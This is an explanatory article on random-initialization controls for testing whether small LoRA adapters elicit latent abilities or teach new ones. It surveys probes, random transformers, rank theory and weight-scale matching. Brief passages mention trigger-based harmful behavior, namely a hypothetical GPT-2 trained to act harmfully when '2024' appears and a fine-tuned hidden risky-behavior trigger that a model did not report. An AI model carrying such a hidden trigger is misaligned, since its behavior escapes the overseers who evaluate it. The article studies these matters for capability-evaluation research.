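# Designing fair random-initialization controls for adapter-based elicitation claims

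## What does a random-initialization control test?

A random-initialization control measures how much of a fine-tuned model's performance depends on its earlier training. Researchers take a training procedure that worked on a pretrained network and repeat it on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Whatever the second network learns to do, it learns without pretraining. The control is relevant to the wider question of whether fine-tuning brings out abilities a language model already had or gives it new ones.

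Pretraining a language model starts from random weights and adjusts them over a very large body of text until the network predicts that text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for one task or style of behavior. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Another method, which takes less compute, freezes the original network, called the base, and trains a small number of extra weights, called the adapter.

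The usual adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022. For each weight matrix that it adapts, LoRA uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the base model's frozen weight matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns, and W is the matrix that the adapted network uses. B and A are trainable. As *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) describes, B has d_out rows and r columns and A has r rows and d_in columns, so their product has the same shape as W₀ but a rank of at most r. The researcher chooses both the rank r, a small number often below 10, and the constant α, which scales the update. Dividing by r keeps the update's strength roughly steady when the rank changes. If W₀ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while a rank-2 adapter has 3,072, about half of one percent as many.

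Training normally begins with B at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted network starts out identical to the base. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) uses the same zero initialization in image models so that training starts from exactly the pretrained function. When the base is random, zero initialization makes training start from exactly the base's random function.

The base also affects what the adapter learns, even though its own weights stay frozen. Each training step updates B using the gradient (α/r)·g(Ax)ᵀ, where x is the activation entering the layer from below and g is the error signal backpropagated from above. Both pass through frozen layers, so replacing a pretrained base with a random one changes both.

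### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning is elicitation when it brings out a latent ability, one that the base model already had but did not show in its behavior. It is teaching when it supplies an ability that the base model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that in both cases the model can start from the same zero-shot score (the score with no task training) and become more accurate with more training data. Comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning therefore does not distinguish elicitation from teaching.

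For people who evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, eliciting a latent ability differs from teaching a new one mostly in how much data and compute it takes. Someone with little of either may be able to elicit a latent ability. Teaching takes more, and Donoway and colleagues expect the amount to be more predictable. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Prompting alone is a poor guide to what a model can do, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* recommends fine-tuning on the task as a more robust method.

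Fine-tuning a model on a task can teach it the task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. An evaluator who trained GPT-2 to do that and then reported a latent capacity for date-triggered sabotage would be mistaking behavior learned from the training set for an ability the model already had.

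The same problem comes up when a weak model supervises a strong one. In these weak-to-strong experiments, researchers fine-tune a strong model on a weaker model's labels, errors included, and test whether it ends up better than its supervisor. The hopeful interpretation of a gain is that the strong model already knew the task and the flawed labels only elicited that knowledge. If the strong model is instead learning the task from the labels, there is much less reason to expect it to avoid their errors. Theorists also study this setup without pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) concerns networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting every gain over a weak supervisor to latent knowledge.

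### The argument from a small adapter

Claims of elicitation often rest on the size of the adapter. The reasoning goes:

1. A small adapter is enough to make the model perform the task.
2. An adapter that small could not hold the ability itself.
3. So the base held it.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) call this the parametric view in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, and they list more than a dozen papers whose results contribute to it. Researchers usually assume premise 2 but measure premise 1 directly. For example, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

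Premise 2 depends on the adapter's size relative to the task, so the fact that an adapter is typically less than 1% of the model does not establish it. Rank-2 adapters on two 768-by-768 matrices in each of 12 layers have 73,728 trainable weights in total, or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A list of ten thousand words, each marked "positive" or "negative", takes less space and is enough to judge whether many film reviews are favorable. Premise 2 is difficult to doubt for a ten-parameter adapter and a hard task, but it needs a test for an ordinary LoRA run on an ordinary classification task.

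Vergara-Browne and colleagues supply the definitions to make this exact. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when the program may also read a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

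An adapter that works on the pretrained base gives an upper bound on the second term but has no bearing on the first. Premise 2 is about the first term, since it is the claim that no program as small as the adapter would be enough without the pretrained weights.

The control trains the adapter on a random base. A program can regenerate a random network from a seed a few bytes long (Vergara-Browne and colleagues count software libraries as part of the machine, so the code for the architecture doesn't add to the program's length). The random network and its adapter together are therefore a complete program for the task that contains no pretraining, and nearly all of its length is the adapter. If that program reaches δ, C(T_δ) is at most about the size of the adapter, and premise 2 is false for that task.

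Failure on the random base is weaker evidence. It means that one search did not find a short program, and nobody can compute whether a shorter one exists. Premise 2 also does not establish the conclusion, however carefully the random arm is designed. If the adapter could not have built the ability from a random network, then the pretrained base held something the adapter needed. But that may have been only ingredients, such as vocabulary and grammar, rather than the ability itself, which the adapter could then have learned easily from the fine-tuning data.

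### Random labels and random networks

The same problem arose earlier with probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations and predict some property of the input, such as each word's part of speech. A probe may succeed because the network encodes parts of speech, or because the probe learned them from its own training data. To help distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trained the same probe to predict the tags. Because the tags have nothing to do with language, the probe has to memorize them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

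On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did nearly the same on the real task, but the second could memorize arbitrary labels almost as well as it could learn the real tags, so its high score is weak evidence about the network underneath. The method remains standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports the selectivity of each of its probes.

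A random-initialization control keeps the real labels but randomizes the network's weights, whereas a control task randomizes the labels and keeps the pretrained network. Hewitt and Liang credit the first idea to Zhang and Bowman (2018) and regard it as complementary to their own control tasks. The two controls can disagree badly about how much a trained component learns on its own. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a prefix, a set of vectors that goes in front of the input and steers a frozen network much as an adapter does, on pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. On real part-of-speech tags, the prefix scored 94.28% with the pretrained network and 13.14% with the random one, while always guessing the most common tag gets 12.58%. By that comparison, the prefix learns almost nothing on its own. In the control task, however, the same prefix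 on pretrained GPT-2 got 74.48% of the random tags right.

Control-task accuracy was 7.66% on the random network and almost 67 points higher on the pretrained one, even though the tags were random and GPT-2 could not have learned them beforehand. Pretraining evidently makes a network easier to train on in general, presumably in part because it keeps words distinct in a form that the prefix can use. Since a meaningless lookup table also produces a gap between a pretrained and a random base, such a gap is hard to attribute entirely to latent ability.

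### The four cells

A random base with an adapter is one cell of a two-by-two design.

| | Frozen base, adapter trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Tests premise 1: is a small adapter enough? | Full fine-tuning: what the adapter's small size costs |
| Random | Tests premise 2: how far do the adapter and its data get without pretraining? | Training from scratch: what the data can teach this architecture with no limit on the adapter |

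People often leave out the right-hand column, but it is needed to interpret a failure in the lower left. If a random network fails both with the adapter and with full training, the fine-tuning data are probably insufficient to teach the task from scratch, and the adapter's size was not the obstacle. If it fails with the adapter but succeeds with full training, the data are sufficient, and the adapter failed either because it had too few trainable parameters or because training through random layers is difficult. Those two explanations have very different consequences for premise 2.

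Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, filled in all four cells, with trained prompt vectors in place of the adapter. They tested factual recall in BERT, an early language model, by having it fill in blanks in sentences, such as the one for Florence in a sentence about Dante's birthplace. Earlier work had optimized prompts on one set of facts, tested them on another, and treated every correct answer as knowledge from pretraining. It assumed that one fact, such as Dante's birthplace, tells you nothing about another, such as John Donne's. That is mostly true, but a simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same facts without a language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It got 59.6% on the relation "member of", largely because anything with "football" in its name tends to belong to FIFA. Trained prompts also recovered a non-trivial number of "facts" from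 a BERT with random weights. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, lists a second study with the same finding. Premise 2 therefore failed on a task where it had seemed too obvious to check.

### The direction of bias

Let P be the score on the pretrained base, R the score on the random base, and R* the score that the random base would have reached with the best settings for it under the same budget. If poor settings cost the random arm h points, then R = R* − h, and

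P − R = (P − R*) + h

When a poor training setup lowers the random arm's score, the researcher credits every lost point to pretraining. Neglecting the pretrained arm would have the opposite effect, but researchers rarely neglect it because it produces the result they want to publish. They tune its learning rate, number of steps and α, then reuse those values for the control, so the errors tend to overstate the effect of pretraining.

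Zhong and colleagues warn that a fully random network is harder to optimize, so it may understate what a prompt can learn from the data. They therefore also tested a BERT with only its input embeddings randomized, and fine-tuned all of a random BERT. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that noise in the random network hinders the prefix, and their results indicate that the effect can be large. On part-of-speech tagging with the same random GPT-2, a probe with a hidden layer reached 47.89% and the prefix reached 13.14%. On the pretrained network, the two methods were nearly equal, at 94.01% and 94.28%. The estimated contribution of pretraining is therefore 46 points with the probe and 81 with the prefix, for the same model, task and data.

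Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a 110-million-parameter language model, and on a randomly initialized copy. On SST-2, a two-way test of whether a film review is positive, the pretrained model scored 49.1% before fine-tuning and 95.0% after it with rank-2 adapters. Without a control, this 46-point rise from training under 1% of the weights looks like elicitation. But the random copy reached 77.5%, so most of the rise did not need pretraining, leaving 17.5 points attributable to it. That gap is best treated as an upper estimate, because Zeng and Lee took their settings from the original LoRA work, which chose them for pretrained models. The dispute over frozen transformers and their learning rates showed that such settings can decide the outcome.

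Zeng and Lee ran the comparison to check a theorem about rank, and made no claim about elicitation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues came closest to using such a control in an argument about what pretraining supplies. They included randomly initialized checkpoints of two language models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, and found that strong performance on their tasks first became accessible with the pretrained checkpoints. Published studies that train LoRA on a random base specifically to defend an elicitation claim are hard to find, though some may be in appendices. The control is familiar in work on probes and tuned prompts but appears to be rare for LoRA, which most small-adapter arguments now concern.

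## How much can a small adapter do on an untrained network?

An adapter on an untrained network can score above chance, as with the random RoBERTa that reached 77.5% on film reviews, so an elicitation claim won't automatically pass the control. In other experiments, training under 1% of a random network's weights was enough to get everything right on some tasks but almost nothing right on others. Anyone planning a control needs to know in advance which kind of task they have.

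### Random transformers that can add

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave small language models random weights and trained only the input and output layers. The input layers were the token embeddings (one vector for each symbol in the vocabulary) and the positional embeddings (one vector for each place in the sequence). The output layer was the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last activations into a score for each possible next symbol. The attention and feed-forward layers in between were frozen at their random values. In a two-layer model of width 1024, the frozen layers hold about 25.2 million weights, and the trained layers made up between 0.4% and 2.4% of the total.

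The four tasks were adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and judging whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten restarts.

| Task | Both ends trained, width 1024 | Both ends trained, width 16 | Only the unembedding trained, width 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
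| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Marker retrieval | 100.0% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

For comparison, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) with all of its weights trained got 53.0% on decimal addition. Memorizing the training set can't explain the perfect score on modular addition, because Zhong and Andreas tested on a held-out 5% of the 39,601 possible pairs. When they trained the input embeddings but not the unembedding, the model memorized instead, getting 68.3% of the training pairs right but only 1.2% of the test pairs.

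Zhong and Andreas also tested a transformer in which a plain running sum replaced attention. It got 17.7% on marker retrieval and 26.4% on decimal addition, so trained embeddings alone aren't enough for those tasks. They need real attention, though random attention is good enough. The same running-sum model got 97.3% on parentheses, so a high score on that task is weak evidence.

Zhong and Andreas's explanation is that the tasks need very few dimensions. A two-layer transformer could in principle do modular addition with a width of six or less. A random network of width 1024 contains many low-dimensional subspaces, and training the embeddings moves the inputs into one where the random layers already compute roughly the right function. They call this subspace selection. In the modular addition model, ten directions account for 72.9% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 42.0% when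 they trained every weight. The ten most variable individual neurons account for only 2.8%, so training did not simply find a small useful subnetwork. They also had a random model of width 512 imitate other random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

That account predicts failure on tasks that need many dimensions, and that is where the failures occur. In one test, the model had to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations, each from a pair of numbers to a third. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorized 80.5% of them, and the random one memorized 4.5%. The fully trained model had two and a half times as many trainable weights, but this doesn't explain the gap, because it also stored more bits per trainable weight (2.88 versus 0.41).

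On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 when fully trained. These losses are equivalent to choosing among roughly 14 and 4 equally likely next tokens, respectively. A fully trained model of width 32, which had a fourteenth as many trainable weights, did about as well as the random one. The random model's sentences were mostly grammatical, but most made no sense.

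Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before any training. If they are right, training the embeddings of an untrained network is a kind of elicitation. This complicates the small-adapter argument, which equates "the base model already had the ability" with "pretraining put the ability there." The random-initialization control tests only the second claim. That is the claim people care about for most purposes, but a paper that runs the control should conclude that pretraining put the ability there, not that the base model already had it.

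### Even smaller adapters

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained far fewer parameters. They placed a soft prefix of six vectors, each with 128 numbers (768 in all), before the input to an untrained one-layer transformer. The task was to predict coin flips. In one version, each sequence came from a coin with an unknown bias, and the best possible predictor estimates the chance of heads as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k heads in n flips. In the other, the coin came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the predictor had to infer which. Both versions require the network to keep something like a running count.

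With the prefix, the untrained transformer came close to the best possible predictor on both versions. Rank-4 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices were also very effective. But Genewein and colleagues tuned the prefix on sequences of 50 flips, and the predictions got worse quickly beyond that length. Pretrained models with a prefix tuned for a single known coin degraded only slightly out to 200 flips. Predicting a single known coin is easier, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that two base models that tie on an ordinary test set might perform differently on a longer or harder one.

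The same prefix did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM, even though the LSTM and the transformer behaved very similarly in these experiments once pretrained. Running the control only on the LSTM would have wrongly suggested that a prefix also does almost nothing for an untrained transformer.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) found a similar result in image recognition, reported in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*. BatchNorm standardizes each feature in a network, then multiplies it by one trainable number and adds another. They trained only those pairs of numbers in randomly initialized image networks and froze everything else. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy with 0.48% of its weights trained, compared with 93.3% for full training. Training switched many features off, leaving 27% of the multipliers within 0.01 of zero.

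Accuracy rose with the size of the random network, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866, because larger networks had more random features to choose from and more trainable parameters. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the correct class was among the best network's top five predictions 32% of the time.

These scores depend heavily on which weights the researcher trains. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of the BatchNorm pair, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 17 to 21 points, and top-five accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. Matching the BatchNorm pair on CIFAR-10 took 8 to 16 such weights per feature. Training only the output layer was worse still, at 2.7% on ImageNet, even though that layer has far more weights. Zhong and Andreas found much the same when they trained only the unembedding. A random base that fails with a trained readout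 may therefore still succeed with an adapter that reaches the earlier layers, so a readout-only control can't replace one that uses the adapter.

### How much rank is enough?

Zeng and Lee's theorem, which their RoBERTa runs were meant to check, concerns when low-rank adapters can turn an arbitrary frozen network into a given target network. Most of the idea is in the linear case. Suppose that the frozen network multiplies its input by L square matrices in turn, W₁ to W_L, and that the target multiplies by a single matrix W̄. The error to correct is

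E = W̄ − W_L⋯W₁

A rank-R adapter on one layer can change the overall product by a matrix of rank at most R, so adapters on L layers can change it by a matrix of rank at most RL. Zeng and Lee prove that the adapters can reach this limit if certain matrices are invertible, which random ones are with probability 1. The smallest achievable error is then the (RL + 1)-th largest singular value of E, which is zero once R ≥ rank(E)/L.

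Take two frozen layers that each leave a two-dimensional input unchanged, and a target that triples the first coordinate and doubles the second. Then E has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and its rank is 2. A single rank-1 adapter can correct the first coordinate, leaving an error of 1 in the second. With one on each layer, the first can add 2 to the first coordinate's multiplier and the second can add 1 to the second's, and the product is exactly the target:

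(I + diag(0, 1)) (I + diag(2, 0)) = diag(3, 2)

Real networks have nonlinear units between the layers. Zeng and Lee deal with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, by making the biases so large that no input is ever negative. The layer is then linear. This is why the theorem needs trainable biases and inputs that stay within a bounded range. They assign M frozen layers to each layer of the target, and for random weights of width D the condition becomes

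R ≥ D/M

In their own test case, D is 16 and the frozen network has four layers to the target's two, so M is 2 and rank 8 is enough. Not counting biases, the adapters then have 1,024 trainable weights and the target has 512. This ratio holds generally, so LoRA on a deep enough random network can reproduce any fully connected network that has about half as many weights as the adapters.

This makes premise 2 (that an adapter so small could not hold the ability) more concrete, since one can ask whether a network half the adapter's size could do the task, but it is only a rule of thumb. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't cover ordinary LoRA, because at width 768, rank 2 would need 384 frozen layers for every layer of the target. The transformer version leaves out skip connections, which every current language model has, and requires a rank of about half the embedding size to reproduce any transformer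 of the same size. At width 768 that is 384, while people use 8. But classifying film reviews doesn't require reproducing a whole network, so falling short of these ranks guarantees neither success nor failure.

Even when a suitable adapter exists, training may not find it. Zeng and Lee constructed theirs from the target network's weights and the inverses of the frozen matrices. Gradient descent has only labeled examples, and it has to send its error signal through random layers. Zeng and Lee explicitly leave optimization and generalization out of their theorems. In the width-16 experiment, gradient descent got close to zero error at rank 8, and with nonlinear units it beat their construction at lower ranks, so the obstacle is not always serious. But according to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the in-depth analyses of gradient descent concern very specialized cases, such as rank-1 adapters,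 linear models or a single ReLU. These results don't justify predicting that LoRA will succeed on a random 12-layer transformer.

### What LoRA often does on a pretrained model

An adapter on a random base has to set up the whole computation, while an adapter on a pretrained base may have to do very little. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where fine-tuning teaches a model something that the examples never state. For instance, they trained Google's language model Gemma 3 12B to pick the cautious option in a series of choices, without labeling any option as cautious. They then tested whether the model would describe itself as cautious.

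A rank-64 adapter on one layer can add vectors to the activations in 64 independent directions, depending on the input. In one experiment, though, the vectors such an adapter added nearly all lay along a single line, across 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the cautious model, the words closest to that direction included "lowering", "cautious" and the Chinese for "reduce".

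A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations. Wang and colleagues trained one directly instead of using LoRA, and it matched or beat LoRA on three of their four tasks. For two of those three, they added the vector only at the codename of the thing the model was learning about. On the fourth task, which concerned a hidden trigger for risky behavior, the model learned the behavior with either method but failed the test of reporting it.

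They hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it, so training only needs to find the right direction and push along it. No one has come much closer to showing how elicitation works inside a model, but this is still a hypothesis, and they call it fuzzy. They chose tasks known for surprising generalization, and on the tasks where the model learned a function or a city, training from different random seeds produced vectors that had little in common.

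The success of a constant vector also doesn't prove latent knowledge, because a constant input can set up a computation that the architecture supports by itself. Genewein and colleagues' prefix was six constant vectors, the same for every input, and it got an untrained transformer to predict coin flips nearly perfectly. But a constant input presumably can't supply the meaning of "cautious" to a network that has never read anything. Training the same steering vector on a randomly initialized copy of Gemma would be an easy way to check.

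### Which tasks are worth controlling

If the random base gets everything right, as it does on modular addition, premise 2 fails, though the pretrained model may still have had the ability before the adapter was trained. This is most likely for algorithmic tasks with small vocabularies and unlimited training data, and for tasks with an easy shortcut, such as balanced parentheses.

With any adapter of ordinary size, the random base will probably score at or near the floor on tasks that need a large store of arbitrary facts or fluent open-ended text. The same is presumably true of free-form answers to school mathematics problems, as in the GSM8K benchmark. On these tasks, the gap between the two bases is just the pretrained model's margin over chance, which was known before anyone ran the control.

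The control is most informative when the random base learns some of the task but not all of it. Classification tasks with real but learnable regularities tend to fall in this range, as sentiment did for RoBERTa and CIFAR-10 did for the BatchNorm networks. The result also depends on the network and the method used to train on it. Marker retrieval rose from 7.5% to 100% with a wider random network. On part-of-speech tagging with a random GPT-2, Li and colleagues' prefix scored at the floor, while their probe scored well above it.

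It makes sense to run the random-initialization arm as a pilot before choosing the task and the adapter. If it scores at the ceiling, a smaller adapter or longer test inputs may bring it down. If it scores at the floor, the researcher can try more data or a larger adapter. If it stays there, the researcher should report that the control could not have produced any other result.

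## Which random network makes a fair comparison?

Before running that pilot, a researcher has to decide how to randomize the network. One option is to give the architecture the random weights it had before pretraining. However, pretraining changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement, so an adapter may do badly simply because the random network's weights have the wrong scale. Other methods copy some statistics of the pretrained weights and randomize everything else, which helps separate the effect of scale from the effect of learned content.

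### Four constructions

A fresh draw samples new weights using the architecture's own initialization scheme. For GPT-2, the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, except that the matrices that write to the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output) get a smaller standard deviation.

For a moment-matched initialization, the researcher computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entries in each pretrained matrix, then draws every entry of the new matrix from a normal distribution with that μ and σ.

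Shuffling randomly rearranges the entries within each pretrained matrix. This keeps every value, including outliers that a normal distribution would almost never produce. Such outliers may be common in trained models. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) reports that after training on images, a GPT-2 initialized with language-pretrained weights had a heavier-tailed weight distribution than one trained from scratch.

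The last construction keeps the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The researcher factors the pretrained matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions, then replaces U and V with random orthogonal matrices:

W′ = U′ΣV′ᵀ

W′ stretches inputs by the same amounts as W, but it stretches different inputs and sends them in different directions. Shuffling W's entries doesn't preserve these amounts, which are W's singular values. For example, if W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its two largest singular values are 3 and 1. A shuffle that moves the 1 next to the 3 changes them to about 3.16 and 0.

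| Random base | What it copies from each pretrained matrix | Storage for a 4096 by 4096 matrix at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Nothing | None |
| Moment-matched | Mean and standard deviation | 4 bytes |
| Shuffled | All values, but not their positions | A histogram of the values |
| Spectrum-matched | 4,096 singular values | About 8 kilobytes |

Storage matters because the argument from a small adapter is about program length. Two numbers per matrix add almost nothing to that length and could hardly contain an ability. The singular values take up a quarter as much space as a rank-2 adapter on the same matrix, which is about 33 kilobytes, so a researcher who uses them should count them toward the program length.

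### How much of pretraining's benefit is scale?

The moment-matched construction comes from image recognition. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) called it "Mean Var" initialization in *Transfusion*, a study of networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned on medical images. The table shows how well ResNet-50, a standard image network, detects diabetic eye disease. Each score is the percentage chance that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one.

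| Training images | Fresh draw | Moment-matched | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, matching the moments recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pretraining. With 100,000, hardly any gap remained. Moment matching also sped up training, though less so in smaller networks. Shuffled weights converged about as fast as moment-matched ones, so the outliers seem not to have mattered. But ImageNet pretraining helped very little on this task, so these results are weak evidence about language.

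The gaps were much larger in the language experiments of Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*. They fine-tuned all the weights of T5-Small, a 60-million-parameter model, on six tasks. In one version, they first pretrained the model on Set, a synthetic task of copying a sequence of random tokens without the repeats. They also fine-tuned a new network with randomly drawn weights, matching the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix in the Set-pretrained model.

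On MTOP, which involves translating requests to a digital assistant into a formal language, the exact-match scores were:

- 38.6% from a fresh draw
- 66.6% from the statistics of the Set model
- 71.7% from the Set model itself
- 81.0% from T5 pretrained on ordinary text

Pretraining on text would therefore appear to add 42 points when compared with a fresh draw, but 14 when compared with the statistics-only control. Better tuning doesn't explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the fresh draw.

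The statistics recovered 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on average across the six tasks and three synthetic pretraining methods, but the results varied a lot. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the Set statistics raised the score from 16.0% to 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across five runs, while pretrained T5 scored 77.4%. They didn't help at all with predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Wu and colleagues took their statistics from synthetically pretrained models rather than from T5 itself, so the 39% is only indirect evidence about a control matched to a language model.

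They then tried copying less. Setting the means of the weight matrices to zero made almost no difference (66.5% on MTOP). Using a single standard deviation for the whole model gave erratic results, from 34.3% to 59.8% depending on which synthetic task supplied it. They also tested the gains in normalization layers, which are trainable multipliers like those in BatchNorm. T5 starts them at 1.0. Starting the ones before attention at 0.2, and leaving everything else fresh, raised MTOP from 38.6% to 56.4%, possibly because the gain multiplies both the queries and the keys in self-attention, so attention scores shrink to 4% of their former size and the network begins by spreading its attention more evenly. A researcher using a fresh-draw control would have attributed this 18-point difference to pretraining, when it came from one badly chosen constant in the standard recipe.

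### Recent tests on transformers

Scale matters less in newer experiments. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models pretrained on simple algorithmic data, with their weights shuffled layer by layer before fine-tuning. Shuffling hurt performance badly on addition and a retrieval task, but less on sorting and language modeling. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), shuffling removed the benefit of procedural pretraining on every task except sorting, where part of it remained.

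Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tried both shuffling and moment matching on a small transformer trained to track the contents of a stack. Both versions were significantly worse than the intact weights at learning to follow chains of links. All three of these studies used bases pretrained on abstract data, so they show that matching weight scale often isn't enough, but they don't measure how much of the benefit of language pretraining comes from scale.

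Garbers and Oh (2026) came closer to testing that in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*. They measured the weights of eleven pretrained GPT-2-style models and found shared patterns. For instance, the overall size of the weights in the matrices that write to the residual stream rises almost linearly with depth. They then started new 24-layer models from random weights that imitated these patterns and trained each on about 6 billion tokens.

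The imitations did not improve validation perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better). It was 21.68 with the standard recipe, 22.06 with imitated scales, and 22.24 with imitated singular values as well. These are single runs, and the imitation was loose. The formula as printed concentrates the singular values most in the early layers, but in the pretrained models the concentration was strongest in the last few layers. No run used a base with an exactly matched spectrum.

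These results can be reconciled with Wu and colleagues'. Garbers and Oh trained every weight for 90,000 steps, long enough to correct a poor starting scale, and training partly overwrote the imposed patterns. Raghu and colleagues found that the benefit of matching disappeared as the amount of data increased. An adapter's base is frozen, so a poor scale remains throughout the run unless the adapter can compensate for it. Scale could therefore matter more in an adapter control than in any of these experiments, though direct tests with LoRA are hard to find. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) is closer in design to an adapter control. It includes a frozen random transformer with correct attention scaling as a control for a frozen slice of Google's Gemma 4 31B with a small trained interface.

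### The same update on different bases

The scale problem is easiest to see in a single matrix. Suppose that W₀ is 4096 by 4096 and that its entries are random with standard deviation 0.02. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about

0.02 × 4096 ≈ 82

Its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input, is about

0.02 × (√4096 + √4096) ≈ 2.6

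A typical input gets half that stretch, about 1.28.

Now put a rank-8 adapter on it with α = 16, so that α/r = 2. Let B start at zero and let the entries of A have variance 1/4096, which gives each row of A a length of about 1. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides out the size of the gradient, so each step moves an entry of B by roughly the learning rate. After 100 steps in a consistent direction at a learning rate of 0.0001, each entry of B is about 0.01 from zero and each column of B has length 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. Multiplying by α/r, the adapter stretches an input that lies along a row of A by about 1.28. (This ignores changes in A, and real steps partly cancel.)

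That is as large as the base's own output for the same input, even though the Frobenius norm of the whole update is only 3.6, or 4% of the base's. A low-rank update puts all of its size into a few directions, so comparing Frobenius norms makes it look weaker than it is.

Adam would produce an update of about the same absolute size on any base, but its relative size would differ:

| Standard deviation of base weights | Frobenius norm of base | Base's typical stretch | Adapter's stretch relative to base |
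|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41 | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 82 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 0.08 | 328 | 5.12 | 0.25 |

An adapter with identical settings can overwhelm one base and barely affect another. The mismatch can also vary within a network. GPT-2's initialization divides the standard deviation of the matrices that write to the residual stream by the square root of their number. A 24-layer model has 48 of them, so the standard deviation falls from 0.02 to about 0.003. In Garbers and Oh's pretrained models, the size of these matrices grows with depth. An update of a given size is therefore likely to be much larger relative to the weights of a randomly initialized base than to those of a pretrained one, particularly in the late layers.

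The researcher can correct for this by adjusting α. Under Adam, doubling α doubles the update after a given number of steps, so if a pretrained matrix has twice the standard deviation of its random counterpart, halving α on the random one gives both the same ratio of update size to weight size. (Under plain gradient descent, doubling α quadruples the update, because α/r scales the gradient as well as the output.) Setting α separately for every matrix is awkward, and a moment-matched base makes it unnecessary.

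Normalization layers don't remove the problem. If a matrix's output went straight into one, multiplying both the base and the update by ten would change almost nothing, because normalization would divide out the factor. But multiplying only the base by ten would still make the update a tenth as large relative to the base. In most language models, the output is added to the residual stream before the next normalization, so the update's effect also depends on how large the rest of the stream is.

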